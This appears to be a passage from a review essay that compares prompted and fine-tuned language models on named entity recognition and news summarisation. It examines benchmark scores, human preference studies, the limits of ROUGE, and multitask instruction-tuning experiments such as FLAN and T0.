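With random demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 72.62, 13 points above the look-up program, so it must be doing more than matching names. But 15 of the 16 systems in the 2003 competition scored higher, and none of them used a large language model. With entity retrieval and verification, GPT-3 beat the best of them, which scored 88.76.

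*GPT-NER* doesn't report a score for extraction without demonstrations either. Zhan and colleagues' table wrongly lists GPT-3's 89.97 on CoNLL-2003 as zero-shot. That is the score for entity retrieval without verification, and the prompts contained labelled examples chosen with a fine-tuned tagger. The mistake probably comes from the headings in *GPT-NER*, where "zero-shot" and "few-shot" refer only to the verification prompt. A reader of the later table would think that GPT-3 could nearly match BERT without seeing any examples. When Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) did leave out the demonstrations, in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model, scored 67.53.

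### Eight labelled sentences

The best evidence for in-context learning in *GPT-NER* comes from a test with very little labelled data. Wang and colleagues cut the CoNLL-2003 training set to eight sentences, with a positive and a negative example of each entity type, and tested on the full test set. They didn't use entity retrieval, and the verification prompt contained no examples. GPT-3 reached an F1 of about 60, while the supervised system scored about zero. With 100 training sentences GPT-3 was still far ahead, but the supervised system improved sharply once it had about a tenth of the training set.

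GPT-3 couldn't have scored 60 by copying from eight sentences. It must have already learned a good deal about people, places and organisations, and the prompt was enough to make it use that knowledge. The model was davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the score doesn't show whether OpenAI had also trained it on extraction.

We can conclude less from the supervised system's score of zero, because the system was a poor choice for so little data. Wang and colleagues used the system that scored best with the full training set. It searches for the best combination of vectors from several pretrained models, and eight sentences provide almost nothing to guide that search. A tagger trained on so few sentences may well learn to mark nothing, since most words aren't part of a name.

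Methods designed for small training sets do much better. *Template-free Prompt Tuning for Few-shot NER* (2021) reports these scores on CoNLL-2003, where K is the number of training examples per entity type:

| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT tagger | 41.87 | 59.91 | 68.66 | 73.20 |
| StructShot (nearest neighbours) | 45.82 | 62.37 | 69.51 | 74.73 |
| EntLM (the paper's own method) | 49.59 | 64.79 | 69.52 | 73.66 |

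*Formulating Few-shot Fine-tuning Towards Language Model Pre-training* (2022) reports 67.90 with five examples per type, using a small BERT model. With so few examples, the choice of tags also affects the score. *Simple and Effective Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition with Structured Nearest Neighbor Learning* found that dropping the separate tag for the beginning of an entity raised F1 by 3 to 4 points, because it left more examples of each remaining tag.

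None of these scores can be compared directly with GPT-3's 60, because they were obtained with five examples per type, and Wang and colleagues' eight sentences may have included fewer. The scores still make it unlikely that a well-chosen supervised method would have scored zero.

*Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared prompted and fine-tuned models given the same small sets of labelled examples. The study used nine datasets, including CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, and tested NER on samples of 250 sentences. The prompted models sometimes scored higher with one or five examples per type, mostly on datasets with few types. With more examples the fine-tuned models scored higher, and with hundreds they were far ahead. GPT-3's lead with eight sentences is therefore probably real, but much smaller than 60 points.

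In a more recent comparison with a suitable baseline, Zhang and colleagues tested a prompted large language model against GLiNER, a small model already trained to find many kinds of entity. They used CrossNER, a collection of texts on AI, literature, music, politics and science, with its own entity types for each subject. For each subject, they put 100 labelled sentences into the large language model's prompt and fine-tuned GLiNER on 100 sentences. The prompted model averaged 79.44 and GLiNER 77.16. The prompted model scored higher in all five subjects, by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

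### Five demonstrations in open models

Zhan and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families. With five demonstrations and no fine-tuning, all scored far below their fine-tuned versions, which reached 93 to 94 on CoNLL-2003. These models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

They also argue that the models had not simply memorised which label belongs to which name. A model that had, they say, would have done well with five demonstrations, and they take the low scores on CleanCoNLL, the corrected version of the corpus, as further evidence. Neither point is very strong. A model may have memorised that Havel is a person and still label boundaries and miscellaneous names differently from the annotators. CleanCoNLL also isn't a new test, because it contains the same sentences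 as the original, with 93% of the labels unchanged.

In their other experiment, Zhan and colleagues replaced the labels PER, ORG, LOC and MISC with the letters A to D. The instructions explained each letter in one version but not in the other. Average F1 on CoNLL-2003 changed by −0.17 with explanations and +0.01 without. The researchers conclude that the models learn to recognise entities and don't depend on memorised labels.

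The models in this test had almost certainly been fine-tuned, so the result is probably not evidence that they can learn a new rule from a prompt. The paper's introduction mentions the symbol test together with prompting, but according to its description of the test, models learn each letter's meaning from the training examples. Performance also didn't drop at all when meaningless letters replaced the labels, which would not be expected from a model given only five demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on thousands of sentences can teach a model four new names for four categories. Testing in-context learning would require putting the letters into the demonstrations given to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on them.

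The test can't rule out memorisation either. A model that remembers Havel as a person can still label the name from memory once it learns that B now means "person".

### Errors that come from annotation guidelines

Annotators follow written guidelines about what counts as an entity, and some of the rules are hard to guess. Wang and colleagues give an example from the nested datasets, where "The bodies of six people" is an entity of type person. A tagger can learn such a rule from thousands of labelled sentences, but a prompt with a few dozen may not contain a relevant case. They suggest that this is one reason GPT-3 fell so far behind on those datasets. Another is that some types, such as "location" and "geographical political entity", are easy to confuse.

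Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem completely. Zhan and colleagues sorted the errors of a fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B and of BERT-MRC, a supervised system built on BERT, on CoNLL-2003. The figures are shares of each model's own errors:

| Error | LLaMA3.1-8B | BERT-MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Right boundaries, wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Marked text that overlaps no gold entity | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Missed an entity | 13.7% | 45.5% |

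They think that LLaMA assigns wrong types because its general knowledge conflicts with the guidelines. For example, in a sentence about "Permian cash prices", the gold label for "Permian" is "miscellaneous", because the guidelines put adjectives derived from names there. LLaMA answered "location", which is sensible given that the Permian is an oil-producing region. It made this error even though its instructions explicitly listed derived adjectives under "miscellaneous" and it had trained on 14,000 sentences labelled that way, which is much more guidance than a prompted model gets from five demonstrations.

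Some of these errors may be the annotators'. Zhan and colleagues count it as a mistake that LLaMA labelled "Super 12" as miscellaneous in a player's quotation about next year's contract. But the Super 12 was a rugby competition, and Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder explicitly include events such as the "1000 Lakes Rally" in that category, so by their description the gold label was wrong.

### Scores of more recent models

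Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on four datasets between January and May 2025. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 with no demonstrations, five random ones and five retrieved ones. They retrieved examples with BM25, a standard search method that ranks sentences by the words they share with the test sentence. This approach needs no fine-tuned tagger, but it needs a large labelled collection to search. For CoNLL-2003 that collection was again the full training set, so "five-shot" understates how many labels the method depends on.

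| Dataset | No demonstrations | 5 random | 5 retrieved | Fine-tuned BERT | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 67.53 | 76.28 | 77.99 | 87.92 | 94.30 |
| MIT-Restaurant | 58.10 | 66.67 | 72.98 | 78.77 | 79.60 |
| MIT-Movie | 59.32 | 63.82 | 66.56 | 61.17 | 71.20 |
| WNUT 2017 | 47.88 | 52.30 | 55.27 | 50.30 | 52.80 |

With five random demonstrations, GPT-4o was far behind BERT on the first two datasets and slightly ahead on the other two. WNUT 2017 consists of social media posts and focuses on new and unusual names, so labelled examples of older names are presumably less useful there. The effect of retrieval varied greatly between models. On CoNLL-2003, it raised GPT-4o's score by 1.7 points and that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, by 14.3, from 69.65 to 83.99.

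Zhang and colleagues apparently tested on a sample of CoNLL-2003, which would give these numbers a margin of error of about 3 points. GPT-4o's recall figures fit a test set of about 462 entities, while the full test set has 5,648.

The BERT baseline is also weak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models given hundreds of demonstrations match or beat fine-tuned BERT. With 500 randomly chosen demonstrations, GPT-4o scored 88.84 on CoNLL-2003, above the 87.92 of their BERT tagger but below the 91.70 and 92.8 that the other two papers report for BERT taggers.

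GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are now old models, and neither writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which do, with older models that don't, giving none of them demonstrations. Across seven datasets (the five CrossNER subjects and the two MIT datasets), GPT-4 averaged 60.1, a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64.0, and Qwen3 8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.4.

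Huang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on about 46,000 NER examples with written-out reasoning, and applied reinforcement learning with about 4,700 more. The model averaged 72.4, but the reinforcement learning used training data from both MIT datasets, so only the CrossNER results test it on new datasets. On CrossNER's five subjects it averaged 74.7, below the 79.4 that Zhang and colleagues got with 100 labelled demonstrations per subject.

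## News summarisation without fine-tuning: when ROUGE and readers disagree

GPT-3 needed thousands of labelled sentences to come close to a fine-tuned tagger on CoNLL-2003, but it needed none to compete with a fine-tuned model at summarising news. In 2022, readers preferred its zero-shot summaries to those of a leading fine-tuned model, even though GPT-3's ROUGE scores were much lower. The readers were probably right about quality, but their preference is weak evidence of transfer to an unseen task, because OpenAI had very likely trained that version of GPT-3 to summarise.

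### GPT-2 and the "TL;DR:" cue

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, could summarise news without fine-tuning. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had been trained on about 8 million web pages. They used CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news stories whose published bullet-point highlights serve as the reference summaries. After each article they added "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online put before a short version of a long text. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, and the first three sentences of that output counted as the summary.

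| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained system at the time | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article (Lead-3) | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

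Lead-3 is a trivial but strong baseline, because journalists put the main facts at the top of a story. The best trained system beat it by only 1.2 points on average. GPT-2 scored ten points below Lead-3 and barely above three random sentences, which had a higher ROUGE-2 score. Radford and colleagues called the performance "rudimentary". The outputs looked like summaries but often focused on the end of the article or confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

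Removing the cue lowered the average by 6.4 points. GPT-2 had evidently learned what usually follows "TL;DR:", and it can only have learned this from web pages where a summary came next. The result is therefore a case of task recognition, and Radford and colleagues present it in much the same way. They hypothesised that a model trained on enough web text would pick up tasks from the examples that occur there naturally. However, the 6.4-point drop doesn't measure skill at summarising. Without the cue, GPT-2 would most naturally continue the article, and new material will share few words with the highlights. The comparison with random sentences is a better measure of skill, and GPT-2 scored almost no higher than they did.

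### Readers' votes on GPT-3

Three years later the prompted model was much better. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems:

- GPT-3, in a version called text-davinci-002 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.
- BRIO, a fine-tuned summariser with the best published scores on CNN/Daily Mail and on XSum, a collection of BBC stories with one-sentence summaries. Each collection had its own version of BRIO.
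- T0, a model trained on many tasks written as prompts, including both of these collections.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-3 had trained on the standard test articles. The researchers therefore collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, published between March and June 2022. They gave GPT-3 no demonstrations and asked it for a three-sentence summary of each CNN article and a one-sentence summary of each BBC article. It kept to the requested number of sentences 98% of the time.

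Sixty people judged the CNN summaries and another sixty the BBC ones, with three people per article. Each saw all three summaries and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers gave no definition of quality and asked people to choose as if they were browsing the web. The table shows the percentage of articles for which a majority made each choice:

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
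|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

GPT-3's lead over the runner-up was statistically significant for both outlets, but readers often disagreed. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60%, at least one reader chose the runner-up.

The CNN comparison is fairer than the BBC one. XSum removes the first sentence of each BBC story and uses it as the summary of the rest. BRIO trained on such pairs often fails on complete articles, and it produced very poor output for about 30% of the BBC stories. Goyal and colleagues replaced these outputs with a better candidate from BRIO's list where there was one. Otherwise they deleted the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again, which often led to factual errors. Much of GPT-3's large lead over BRIO on BBC articles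 is therefore due to BRIO's odd training data.

GPT-3's summaries were also longer. Its CNN summaries averaged about 68 words, against 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, and its one-sentence BBC summaries were over a third longer than the other systems'. GPT-3's summaries covered more of the article but had fewer names and numbers per 100 words. Some readers may have preferred them simply because they gave more information.

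The readers also didn't see any Lead-3 summaries, although an earlier OpenAI study gave reason to include them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to write summaries that hired labellers would choose. The labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. The 2022 votes show that GPT-3 beat two trained models, but not whether it would have beaten the opening of the article.

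### Why ROUGE gave the opposite ranking

Goyal and colleagues also computed ROUGE on 500 articles from each of four standard test sets. These are the ROUGE-L scores, with PEGASUS, another fine-tuned summariser, added because no version of BRIO existed for Newsroom:

| Test set | PEGASUS | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 28.23 | 31.44 | 28.46 | 24.71 |
| Daily Mail | 36.65 | 39.21 | 33.95 | 28.08 |
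| XSum | 39.63 | 41.04 | 35.84 | 20.60 |
| Newsroom | 35.68 | – | 21.41 | 22.18 |

GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE points below BRIO on CNN and 20 below on XSum. Goyal and colleagues note that it even scored below the Lead-3 results reported in earlier papers. On Daily Mail, for instance, GPT-3 scored 38.68 on ROUGE-1 and 14.24 on ROUGE-2, while Radford and colleagues report 40.38 and 17.66 for Lead-3 on CNN and Daily Mail together.

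*Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Transformers for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) had already reported that a higher ROUGE score doesn't consistently mean readers will find the summary better. Here, the summaries readers preferred scored lower on ROUGE by much more than 5 points, although researchers usually trusted gaps of about that size or larger.

BRIO scored higher on ROUGE mainly because it had trained on references like those in the test. GPT-3's instructions gave only the number of sentences, with no indication that CNN's highlights are terse and full of names and figures, or that an XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC story.

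T0's scores support this explanation. T0 was also a prompted model, but it had trained on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. On those collections it beat GPT-3 by between 4 and 15 points. Newsroom was the only one of the four that T0 had not trained on, and there it scored slightly below GPT-3. If T0 had simply been the better summariser, its lead should have carried over to Newsroom. (On CNN articles, where its ROUGE-L was higher than GPT-3's, readers voted it the worst of the three systems two times out of three.)

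The readers judged articles from 2022, but the ROUGE scores came from older ones, which leaves a gap in the argument. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) closed it in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* by collecting ratings and computing ROUGE on the same articles. The fine-tuned models still scored higher on ROUGE-L, although people rated summaries from the best instruction-tuned GPT-3 as more relevant on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.

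Zhang and colleagues also had people rate the references themselves, on 100 articles from each collection. Three people marked every summary as faithful or unfaithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The references did worse than most of the automatic systems. The XSum references averaged only 0.37 for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Low faithfulness would be expected when the reference is a sentence removed from the article, because the remaining text doesn't support facts that appeared only in that sentence.

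ROUGE agrees better with human ratings when the reference summaries are better. Across systems, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and rated relevance on CNN/Daily Mail was fairly high, at 0.72. On XSum, the correlation between ROUGE-L and rated faithfulness was −0.27, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the XSum references with summaries by hired writers, the correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive.

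Replacing ROUGE with another automatic metric didn't resolve the disagreement with readers in Goyal and colleagues' study. BERTScore also ranked BRIO above GPT-3 on every test set where both systems' summaries were available. Several other metrics compare a summary with the article instead of a reference, but none matched the readers' ranking on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Most of the factuality metrics gave GPT-3 low scores outside XSum, although the researchers rarely found a factual error in its summaries. Some of these metrics were trained on the same references as examples of correct summaries, and they tended to give lower scores to systems that reworded the article more.

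### Whether summarisation was new to GPT-3

The 2022 articles were new to GPT-3, and its prompts contained no demonstrations, but summarisation itself may not have been new to it. Although Goyal and colleagues didn't know exactly how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, the previous version, like InstructGPT, had been trained on requests for summaries. As far as they knew, that version had not been trained on the standard summarisation datasets.

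GPT-3 and BRIO had therefore both been trained on summarisation, but in different ways. BRIO had learned to match reference summaries, and it won on ROUGE, which scores that match. OpenAI's instruction tuning trained GPT-3 to give answers that people like, and GPT-3 won the vote on which summaries people preferred.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models, some with instruction tuning and some without, to find out what made the difference. The table gives part of their results, with faithfulness scored from 0 to 1 and coherence from 1 to 5.

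| System | Faithful, CNN/DM | Coherent, CNN/DM | Faithful, XSum | Coherent, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, no demonstrations | 0.76 | 2.65 | 0.80 | 2.78 |
| GPT-3 175B, five demonstrations | 0.99 | 3.95 | 0.69 | 4.69 |
| Instruction-tuned 350M, no demonstrations | 0.88 | 4.02 | 0.81 | 3.90 |
| Instruction-tuned 175B, no demonstrations | 0.99 | 4.15 | 0.97 | 4.41 |
| Instruction-tuned 175B, five demonstrations | 0.98 | 4.13 | 0.77 | 4.83 |
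| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 0.58 | 4.68 |
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 0.37 | 4.13 |

Without demonstrations, an instruction-tuned model with 350 million parameters wrote better summaries than plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. (Zhang and colleagues inferred the sizes of the instruction-tuned models from their names.) Plain GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction or produced irrelevant text. After summarising one article, for example, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than size for zero-shot summarisation.

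This conclusion fits the data, but the experiment can't separate two possible effects of instruction tuning. The tuned models had learned to follow prompts, and they had probably also practised summarising. Zhang and colleagues list the quality of the summaries used in tuning as one possible reason for the models' success. Separating the two effects would require a model tuned on many instructions but no summarisation tasks.

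The results for GPT-3 without instruction tuning are better evidence for in-context learning. Five demonstrations raised its coherence on CNN/Daily Mail from 2.65 to 3.95 and its faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99, which put it level with BRIO. The five articles in the prompt were only 50 to 150 tokens long. GPT-3 must already have been able to summarise after its training on web text, and the demonstrations made it do so reliably. As with GPT-2 and "TL;DR:", the most plausible explanation is task recognition.

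The model also picked up faults in the reference summaries from the demonstrations. On XSum, five demonstrations lowered the instruction-tuned model's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77, while coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. The model had started to write like an XSum reference, a smooth sentence with details that the article doesn't support. So the examples affected more than the choice of task. An evaluation that measured only coherence would have counted the few-shot prompt as an improvement.

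Goyal and colleagues also tested requests that are less common than a general summary. When they asked for summaries focused on one name from the article, people preferred GPT-3's version 70% of the time over that of CTRLSum, a model fine-tuned to accept such keywords. GPT-3 did less well when asked about an aspect of the story, such as who was under investigation, and simple prompts of this sort often failed. The keyword result shows that GPT-3 could adapt a familiar task to a specification in the prompt, which is a more modest achievement than learning a new kind of task.

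### Hired writers, and how many articles a comparison needs

If the standard references are poor, beating them doesn't show that a model writes as well as a person. Zhang and colleagues therefore hired six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took roughly 12 to 15 minutes. The researchers adjusted the model's prompt until its summaries averaged 52 words, against 53 for the writers, so that length wouldn't decide the outcome.

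Six annotators then compared 100 pairs each without knowing which summary came from the model. Overall, they preferred the model's summaries and the writers' equally often, although the model's copied runs of about 12 words from the article on average and the writers' copied runs of about 2. Zhang and colleagues had expected the writers to fit in more information by rephrasing, but the annotators judged the more heavily reworded summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time.

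The totals were equal because the annotators' preferences cancelled out. Each annotator had a fairly stable preference, some for the model's summaries and some for the writers'. Their agreement on overall preference was 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One annotator had also been among the writers and rephrased heavily when writing, yet chose the model's summaries 57% of the time.

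Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, argue that about 50 articles are enough to tell which of two models people prefer. They had people rank summaries by three models (GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM) for 100 articles from each of three collections, then drew 1,000 smaller samples from those 100. The preferred model was always the same with 50 articles as with all 100, but occasionally changed with 25.

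This rule is safe only when one model is clearly ahead. If readers prefer a model for 54% of articles, about a quarter of random 50-article samples will show them preferring its rival. Shaib and colleagues also say that small samples don't give a reliable estimate of how strong a preference is. By this standard, 100 articles were enough for Goyal and colleagues to establish that GPT-3 beat BRIO, but the 58% figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

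A claim that readers prefer one system is incomplete without the question they were asked, because the purpose of the summary can matter more than the number of articles. When Shaib and colleagues asked for an overall ranking on CNN/Daily Mail, people preferred StableLM to GPT-4 for only 21% of articles. When asked which summary best captured the main details of the event, they preferred StableLM for 76%.

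Language models can also judge summaries, which is much cheaper. GPT-4, given the same instructions as the annotators, agreed with their choice of winner in 78% of Shaib and colleagues' 36 comparisons. ROUGE-1 also agreed in 78%, BERTScore in 56%, and G-Eval, a popular method in which a language model assigns scores, in 44%. ROUGE did well here partly because none of the three models tested had been fine-tuned on a single collection's references, as BRIO was.

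Scores from a model judge can also bunch together at the top of the scale. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded summaries by five systems on three public collections of long documents. Every system averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for avoiding invented content. A separate test used two pairs of collections, each summarised both one document at a time and in groups. In all four settings, the system with the highest ROUGE-L score was different from the one the judge rated best. Fahimi and colleagues had no human preferences to show which measure was right.

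### Longer documents and the models of 2026

By 2023 some researchers thought that summarisation was nearly solved. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan found that people preferred language models' summaries to human-written ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reach the opposite conclusion with much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model received an instruction but no demonstrations.

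The five datasets are a long way from single news stories:

| Dataset | What the model summarises |
|---|---|
| CNNSum | Long stretches of Chinese web novels |
| SciNews | Research papers, for general readers |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles about one event |
| VISTA | Recorded talks about scientific papers |
| EurLexSum | EU legal documents in 24 languages |

For each of 1,820 documents, three people saw the human reference and the five models' summaries in random order, without being told that one was human. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The human summary ranked above each model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

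The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source, so their higher informativeness scores didn't come from including more text. When the five models judged the summaries, with no model judging its own, they chose the human ones even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons.

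Only part of this conflicts with the earlier studies. Goyal and colleagues compared a prompted model with fine-tuned ones. Liu and colleagues tested no fine-tuned summarisers, so their results can't show that fine-tuning would have done better. The conflict is with the finding that GPT-3 matched hired writers, and it needs explaining because the models of 2026 are far better than GPT-3.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that earlier studies asked for a single overall preference, which lets fluent writing hide missing content. This can't be the main reason, because their 66% to 90% figure also comes from an overall ranking, and Zhang and colleagues found the model about level with the writers even when faithfulness, coherence and relevance were rated separately. But rating informativeness first may have made Liu and colleagues' raters give it more weight in the ranking.

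The choice of raters probably contributed. Liu and colleagues admitted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores agreed well with an expert's on 20 test documents, and later dropped anyone whose scores differed too much from the others'. Agreement on every quality was at least 0.70. Such raters apply the experts' standard consistently, whereas the readers in the news studies followed their own tastes.

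Harder documents are a more convincing reason. Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length. Humans led in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest third and 0.54 on the longest, and their lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. In coherence, the models were slightly ahead on short papers, but humans were ahead on long ones. A news story of a few hundred words leaves little room for such differences.

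The references were also better, because the EU's official summaries and the novel editors' synopses were written to summarise, whereas CNN's highlights and the BBC's opening sentences were used as summaries because of how the web pages were designed. To check whether seeing the references in training had helped or hurt the models, Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools. The writers had up to two hours for each, far longer than the freelancers in the news study took. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, for example from 0.34 to 0.43 points for informativeness on SciNews.

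A journalist who explains a research paper can add background from elsewhere, which gave some human summaries an advantage that has little to do with summarising. When Liu and colleagues checked each claim against the source document alone, the human summaries on SciNews scored 0.69 for factual support, below all five models (0.72 to 0.75). On the other four datasets, the human summaries were ahead by about 0.06. When evidence from the web was added, they led on SciNews too. Correct outside information can be a strength or a fault, depending on what the summary is for.

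More elaborate prompts narrowed the gap a little. On a subset of 120 documents, human summaries beat the models' summaries on informativeness 75% of the time when the prompt was a single sentence, 71% with detailed instructions and 66% when the models first listed the main claims and their evidence. Liu and colleagues ran the models between March and May 2026 and describe the results as a snapshot, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

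### Release notes: a domain where fine-tuned models score higher

Fine-tuned models keep a large lead in ROUGE on some specialised summaries. In *ReleaseEval*, Meng, Ren and Visser (2025) tested how well models could turn the short messages developers attach to each code change into release notes, which tell users what has changed in a new version of a program. After fine-tuning on about 76,000 examples, LLaMA3.1-8B reached a ROUGE-L of 49.9. The best zero-shot score was 31.4, from another 8-billion-weight model, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights got 27.4.

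Much of this lead probably comes from knowing the format. Many release notes have a heading such as "What's Changed", credit each change to a developer and end with a link to the full list. The zero-shot prompt was an instruction to summarise the key changes, with no description of this format. We can't fairly conclude from 27.4 that the larger model understood the changes less well.

A note can also score highly and still contain serious errors. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the fine-tuned Ministral-8B received the same messages arranged to show how the changes branched and merged. Its note scored 66 on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, compared with the model's average of 43. Most of the listed changes match the reference, but the note credits several of them to the wrong developers. The model may have taken the names from other notes from the same project, which were probably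 in its training data.

Three experts rated 100 of the fine-tuned model's notes and gave them about 4 out of 5 for completeness. They rated no zero-shot notes, so the study can't show whether people would also prefer the fine-tuned model. ROUGE does show that fine-tuning taught the models to produce notes that look like the ones developers publish.

The gap can be much smaller on summaries of scientific papers. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) tested Gemma 2, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion weights, on SciTLDR, a collection of computer science papers with very short summaries. The method raises the probability of any word that would repeat a two-word sequence from the source. Given only the abstract, the model came within 2.9% of the ROUGE-L of a system fine-tuned on about 2,000 expert summaries, though it was further behind on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. Iyer and Caragea describe Gemma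 2 as not trained for summarisation, which is doubtful for an instruction-tuned model, given how common requests for summaries are. Their method improves ROUGE by encouraging copying, and in their human evaluation it also made the summaries more faithful.

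## Models trained on many tasks and tested on held-out ones

Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how much GPT-3 had been trained on summarisation before readers judged its summaries. Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can control this by grouping existing datasets into kinds of task, training the model on some kinds and testing it on the rest. Four projects from 2021 and 2022 used this design, and each reported that training on many tasks raises scores on held-out ones. But none of the four held out summarisation or NER, so they are only indirect evidence about either.

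### What each project held out

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one sentence implies another. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, then fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights to produce FLAN. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate copy of the model on the other clusters. Some earlier work had called a task unseen if only the test dataset was missing from training. Wei and colleagues required the whole cluster to be missing, and sometimes a related one too, such as paraphrase detection when they tested NLI.

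Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a single model, T0, with 11 billion weights, and held out four kinds of task at once: NLI, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors, each with a written definition and examples. They held out 12 of the 76 task types, a total of 154 tasks. They also removed any training task built from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. Otherwise, a model could have trained on sentences from WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, in one task and been tested on them in another. Each prompt for their model, Tk-Instruct, contained a definition and two demonstrations.

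In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) started from GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights, and trained it specifically to use demonstrations. At each training step, the prompt contained several examples of one task followed by another input, and the weights were adjusted to make the correct answer to that input more probable. At test time, the model got 16 demonstrations of a new task, and its weights stayed fixed. They used 142 datasets in seven splits, four of which hold out a whole kind of task, such as question answering.

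Summarisation was a training task for FLAN, T0 and some versions of MetaICL. Wei and colleagues didn't test FLAN on it because most of the articles exceeded the model's input limit of 1,024 tokens. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL only on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. *Super-NaturalInstructions* comes closest to testing both summarisation and named entity recognition (NER), since its held-out task types include title generation and keyword tagging. A title is a very short summary, but keyword tagging isn't much like NER. In one keyword-tagging task, the model names the main subject of a medical abstract, and the keyword doesn't have to occur in the text.

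### Which baselines the models beat

Given the best instruction template for each dataset, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Wei and colleagues chose those templates using labelled examples. FLAN and GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so a better baseline for measuring the effect of fine-tuning is FLAN's own base model. The FLAN scores below are averages over templates:

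| Test | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| Writing sentences from database facts (WebNLG, ROUGE-L) | 11.8 | 56.5 | 43.4 | 58.8 |
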